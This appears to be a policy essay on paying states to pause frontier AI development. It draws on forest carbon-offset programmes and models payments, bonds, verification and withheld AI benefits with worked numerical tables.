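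Under the protections Harack and colleagues describe, both sides would check the equipment and control access to it, and each might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device that stores data. The centre could also encrypt everything that leaves it, so that reading the output requires keys from both sides. A state would then find it much harder to take home a model trained there, although Harack and colleagues warn that it might still smuggle data out.

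Such a centre could be slow to build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that rivals may need years of joint work before they trust the hardware, because any of several suppliers could have hidden a weakness in the chips. An agreement could start with a cash bond and move chips abroad as the centres became ready.

### What a delay in AI is worth

Some forest programmes give fewer credits for storage that may not last. The same approach could work for AI agreements if delaying development has value even when it later resumes. The value of delaying a carbon emission depends on how quickly the damage from a tonne grows compared with the discount rate, while the value of delaying AI development depends mostly on what people do with the extra time.

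Suppose a dangerous system would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe, and a payment postpones the system by four years. The table shows how much the delay reduces the expected harm, discounted at 5% a year.

| During the four years | Reduction in expected harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 18% |
| The danger grows by 5% a year | 0% |
| Safety research cuts the danger by 10% a year | 46% |
| The danger grows by 5% a year and research cuts it by 10% a year | 34% |

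The 18% comes entirely from discounting, so someone who gives harm to future people the same weight as harm today would value that delay at zero. Safety research can make a pause in AI development useful even without discounting, because it lowers the chance that the harm ever happens, whereas storing carbon for 30 years doesn't make its later release any less damaging. But the danger from AI could also grow during a pause if companies keep installing chips, which would let development move faster when it restarts.

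Gan assumes a much larger benefit than the 10% in the table. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage of development to about 36% of what it would have been. Gan chose this rate to match a scenario in which a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, so the rate is not evidence of how productive safety research would be.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour a worldwide halt but list "Not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. They would lift the halt only when researchers had good reason to think development could resume safely, which might take decades. A four-year payment could run out long before then, so a payer should fund safety research as well as the pause, and judge the agreement partly by what the research achieves.

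The delay is also shorter if other countries keep working. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Gan is more hopeful about a pause by the leader alone, because followers learn from the leader's discoveries and slow down as they run out of things to copy. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up.

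A payer who bought a four-year pause from the leader alone might delay the most advanced AI by only six to twelve months. At a 5% discount rate, and if safety did not improve during the delay, that would reduce the expected harm by 2% to 5%, compared with 18% for a full four years. The payer should pay for the expected delay worldwide, much as a forest programme should deduct clearing that moves elsewhere.

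### When would a paid state resume?

Yearly payments let the payer stop paying if the state stops complying. But every year they have to be worth more to the state than resuming what it agreed to stop, just as payments to a landowner have to compete with crop prices.

Suppose a payer offers a state $10 billion at the end of each year for as long as it holds back. At a 5% discount rate, payments that continue for ever are worth $10 billion ÷ 0.05, or $200 billion today. Resuming development would be worth $150 billion to the state, and that value grows by 10% a year as chips and algorithms improve. The state does better by resuming when:

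**R × (1 + h)^t > V + B**

R is the initial value of resuming, h is its yearly growth and t is the number of years since the start. V is the value of the payments still to come, and B is any bond the state would forfeit. The state receives the interest on the bond while it complies.

| Years since the start | Value of resuming | Payments still to come | Payments plus a $100 billion bond |
|---|---|---|---|
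| 0 | $150 billion | $200 billion | $300 billion |
| 3 | $200 billion | $200 billion | $300 billion |
| 7 | $292 billion | $200 billion | $300 billion |
| 8 | $322 billion | $200 billion | $300 billion |

Resuming becomes worth more than the payments after about three years without a bond, and after a little over seven years with one. Neither arrangement lasts, because the value of resuming keeps growing relative to a cost that doesn't grow.

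A lump sum of $200 billion paid at the start would cost the payer the same in today's money as the yearly payments, but it wouldn't deter the state from resuming, because the state could keep the money and gain another $150 billion by resuming the next day. Patell and Guest likewise point out that sunk costs give a country no reason to choose one action over another, since it has already paid them whatever it does next.

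The next table changes one or two parts of the original deal at a time.

| Change | Years until resuming pays |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| The state posts a $100 billion bond | 7.3 |
| Payments start at $4 billion and rise by 3% a year | 4.4 |
| Payments start at $10 billion and rise by 3% a year | 18.3 |
| The value of resuming grows by 5% a year | 5.9 |
| The state gives up enough chips to halve the value of resuming | 10.3 |
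| The state gives up those chips, and growth slows to 5% | 20.1 |
| Inspectors take two years to notice that the state has resumed | 2.0 |
| Payments stop after 20 years | 0 |
| The state sees a 5% chance each year that the payer will stop for good | 0 |

Payments that start at $4 billion a year and rise by 3% annually have the same initial value, $200 billion, as a flat $10 billion a year. They deter for longer because more of the money is still to come in later years. Starting at $10 billion a year and rising at the same rate works much better but costs $500 billion. No payer could match 10% growth indefinitely. By year 20, resuming would be worth about $1 trillion, and a flat payment would have to be $50 billion a year to compete.

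In this example, giving up chips does more than the bond because it directly reduces what the state would gain by resuming. It also costs the payer nothing extra unless the state demands compensation. If the value of resuming fell each year because equipment wore out and the state couldn't replace it, the original $10 billion would be enough permanently. That would also require limits on research, since better algorithms would make the remaining chips more useful.

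The last two rows are the most discouraging, because the payments wouldn't deter the state even on the first day. Twenty years of payments are worth only $125 billion at that point, less than the $150 billion from resuming, and the contract would need to run for more than 28 years to deter the state. A 5% yearly chance that the payer will stop has an even larger effect, cutting the value of an unlimited promise to about $95 billion. *Sharing the AI Windfall* identifies credibility as a key challenge for agreements to share the benefits of AI. Mexico's forest budget fell by more than two-thirds in a year, and a state might reasonably doubt that foreign legislators would approve $10 billion annually for decades. The payer could post a bond too, or put several years of payments in a fund it couldn't withdraw from.

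### The state's reasons besides money

A state also has to consider its own safety and what its rivals will do. Aarne and Petrie include both in a simple model of two powers. They set the value of an agreement that both sides keep at 1, the value of winning an AI race at 1.5, and the value of losing it at 0. A race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe, which is also worth 0. If p is the chance that a state wins by breaking the agreement first, breaking it is worth:

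**1.5 × 0.9 × p**

This exceeds 1 only if the state thinks it has more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, a 56% chance is enough. Aarne and Petrie note that the trailing power could offer concessions to keep the leader in the agreement. A yearly payment that stopped when the leader broke the agreement would do the same. If the payment raised the value of staying from 1 to 1.2, and winning was worth 1.5, the leader would gain by leaving only if it thought its chance of winning was above 89%.

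The model probably makes agreements look somewhat too stable, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Most governments would rather lose a race to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe, so losing should be worth more than 0, which would make racing less frightening.

A payment that makes resuming unprofitable may fail if a state thinks its rival is about to resume. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes a model by Tan in which each side fears that the other will move first. Over a range of values that Tan calls the "Suicide Region", both sides race although the expected result is negative for them. The paper proposes a voluntary fund, financed from the profits of the race, that would speed up safety research and eventually close this region.

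Gan's model shows how the temptation can grow while everyone complies. Chips accumulate during the pause, so a state that cheats needs less and less time to catch up. In the main example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to less than six after two years. Each side then has less time to respond, and has to spend more on monitoring to deter the other:

| | Months that cooperation can last |
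|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both sides also do agreed, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much, without the agreed research | 31.8 |

If monitoring costs twice as much as in the main example, cooperation fails from the start. These dates depend on invented national payoffs and on computing power doubling every six months, so they aren't forecasts. They still suggest that a payer should spend some of its money on inspectors and stop states from adding chips during the pause. Paying both sides yearly could also make the agreement last longer, but they might spend the money on more chips.

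### Benefits that can be withheld

A payer could offer AI services instead of cash and withdraw them if the state resumed the activity it had agreed to stop. Dennis and colleagues divide the possible benefits into development resources such as chips and data, access to finished models, and a share of the profits. They suggest governments could make any of these conditional on joining an international agreement. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) also treat incentives as something a treaty would need, alongside auditing and verification.

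Several proposals would penalize states by restricting their access to computing power or advanced chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests that a state that commits serious or repeated violations could lose access to shared, supervised computing power. Under the "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), members would restrict exports of large quantities of advanced chips to states that inspectors had not found compliant.

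A benefit suits this purpose if the provider can take it away and the state can't use what it has already received to resume development. The common options differ widely on both points.

| Benefit | Can the provider withdraw it? | Does it add to latent capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Future payments only | Yes, if the state spends it on chips or research |
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, immediately | Somewhat, since it can help with AI research |
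| Supervised computing power abroad | Yes, if the host cooperates | Somewhat, since staff gain experience |
| Chips that need a licence to run | Yes, unless the state breaks the lock | A lot if the state breaks the lock |
| Ordinary chips | Future deliveries only | A lot |
| Model weights or training methods | No | A lot |

Access to a model over the internet does well on both points, and becomes more valuable as businesses and public services come to depend on it. But it would mean little to a state whose own models were just as good, so it is better suited to states that are behind in AI. The provider would also have to watch for users trying to copy the model or design a stronger one.

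The payment model can show when such a benefit backfires. Suppose the state gets $10 billion a year in cash plus access to AI worth $5 billion a year. Together these are worth $300 billion, so resuming becomes the better option after 7.3 years, rather than after three with cash alone. If the access also helps the state to resume, and raises the starting value of doing so from $150 billion to $200 billion, the deal holds for only 4.3 years. At a starting value of $225 billion, it holds for three years, the same as with cash alone. Above that, the state would resume sooner than if it had received only the cash.

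Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI technology can also narrow the gap between leader and follower. A follower that had no chance of winning a race might then enter one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that computing power shared for safety research can also help to build harmful systems, but argues that a state would struggle to hide such work on equipment its rivals also use. Supervised access to chips is therefore safer than delivering them.

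Withdrawing access could hurt hospitals and companies that had nothing to do with the violation. A provider might also threaten to withdraw access over an unrelated dispute, and Dennis and colleagues list such coercion among the risks of benefit sharing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that certain approved models could always be allowed to run on licensed chips, whatever the authorities decide. That guarantee would make the arrangement easier to accept but weaken the penalty. A reasonable compromise would be to protect essential services and withdraw access for everything else.

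### How far the carbon comparison goes

The most serious objection to comparing AI with forests is that a single violation could do unlimited harm. Forest programmes can tolerate some losses because each tonne of carbon released does about the same small amount of damage. Scher and colleagues think that one superintelligence with goals that conflict with people's interests would plausibly lead to human extinction. Restraint by other states could not make up for that.

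Suppose ten states hold back under an AI agreement, and each has a 2% chance of breaking out in any year. On average, 98% of them comply each year, which would be an excellent result for a forest programme. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one state breaks out within ten years is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. If a single breakout is enough for a catastrophe, the average compliance rate is almost useless as a measure of the danger.

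AI also has no equivalent of the tonne of carbon dioxide, which has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it. Christoph, who favours learning from carbon markets, warns that "Compute is not harm". The same chips can run a medical model or train a dangerous one, and better algorithms change what a given amount of computing power can do. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed treaty thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 calculations, a 10,000-fold difference. These thresholds trigger different rules, but the range still shows little agreement about when training becomes risky.

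States react to one another more strongly than landowners do. If one state resumes AI development, its rivals may feel that they have to follow, whereas an owner who clears a forest gives the neighbour little extra reason to do the same.

Christoph supports the comparison by pointing out that computing power can at least be counted. Cloud companies already meter and bill for it, and regulators can check it more easily than they can judge a model's capabilities. Europe's carbon market also began badly, with too many permits and a price crash, but the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%. Other policies contributed to that fall, and an AI agreement might not recover from a bad start as a carbon market can. Still, Christoph is right that a government doesn't need perfect control to change what companies find profitable.

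The incentive problem is also much the same. In both cases, one party pays another not to do something it could still do, and the reward for doing it may rise after they sign the contract. Whether the payment deters a landowner or a state depends on what each would lose by going ahead, and assessing that doesn't require a unit for AI comparable to tonnes of carbon.

AI restraint is in one respect easier to buy than forest protection, because a state that built a dangerous AI system could be among its victims, while a landowner suffers only a tiny part of the climate damage from clearing a forest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to examine when that risk would make pausing a state's own best choice. It cites earlier work by Katzke and Futerman, who argue that rivals would both do best by holding back, as long as each trusts the other to do the same. Finke assumes that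 states willing to sign an agreement would see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war looked in the 1960s. Such states might need inspections more than money. Payments would matter most for a government that saw little danger in AI, which would also demand the highest price.

Forest programmes offer more guidance on how to pay states for restraint in AI development than on how to account for that restraint. A government could adopt yearly payments and bonds without creating tradable credits for AI. If states could buy credits for another state's restraint, as airlines buy forest credits, a buyer could offset its own development on paper and still build a dangerous system.
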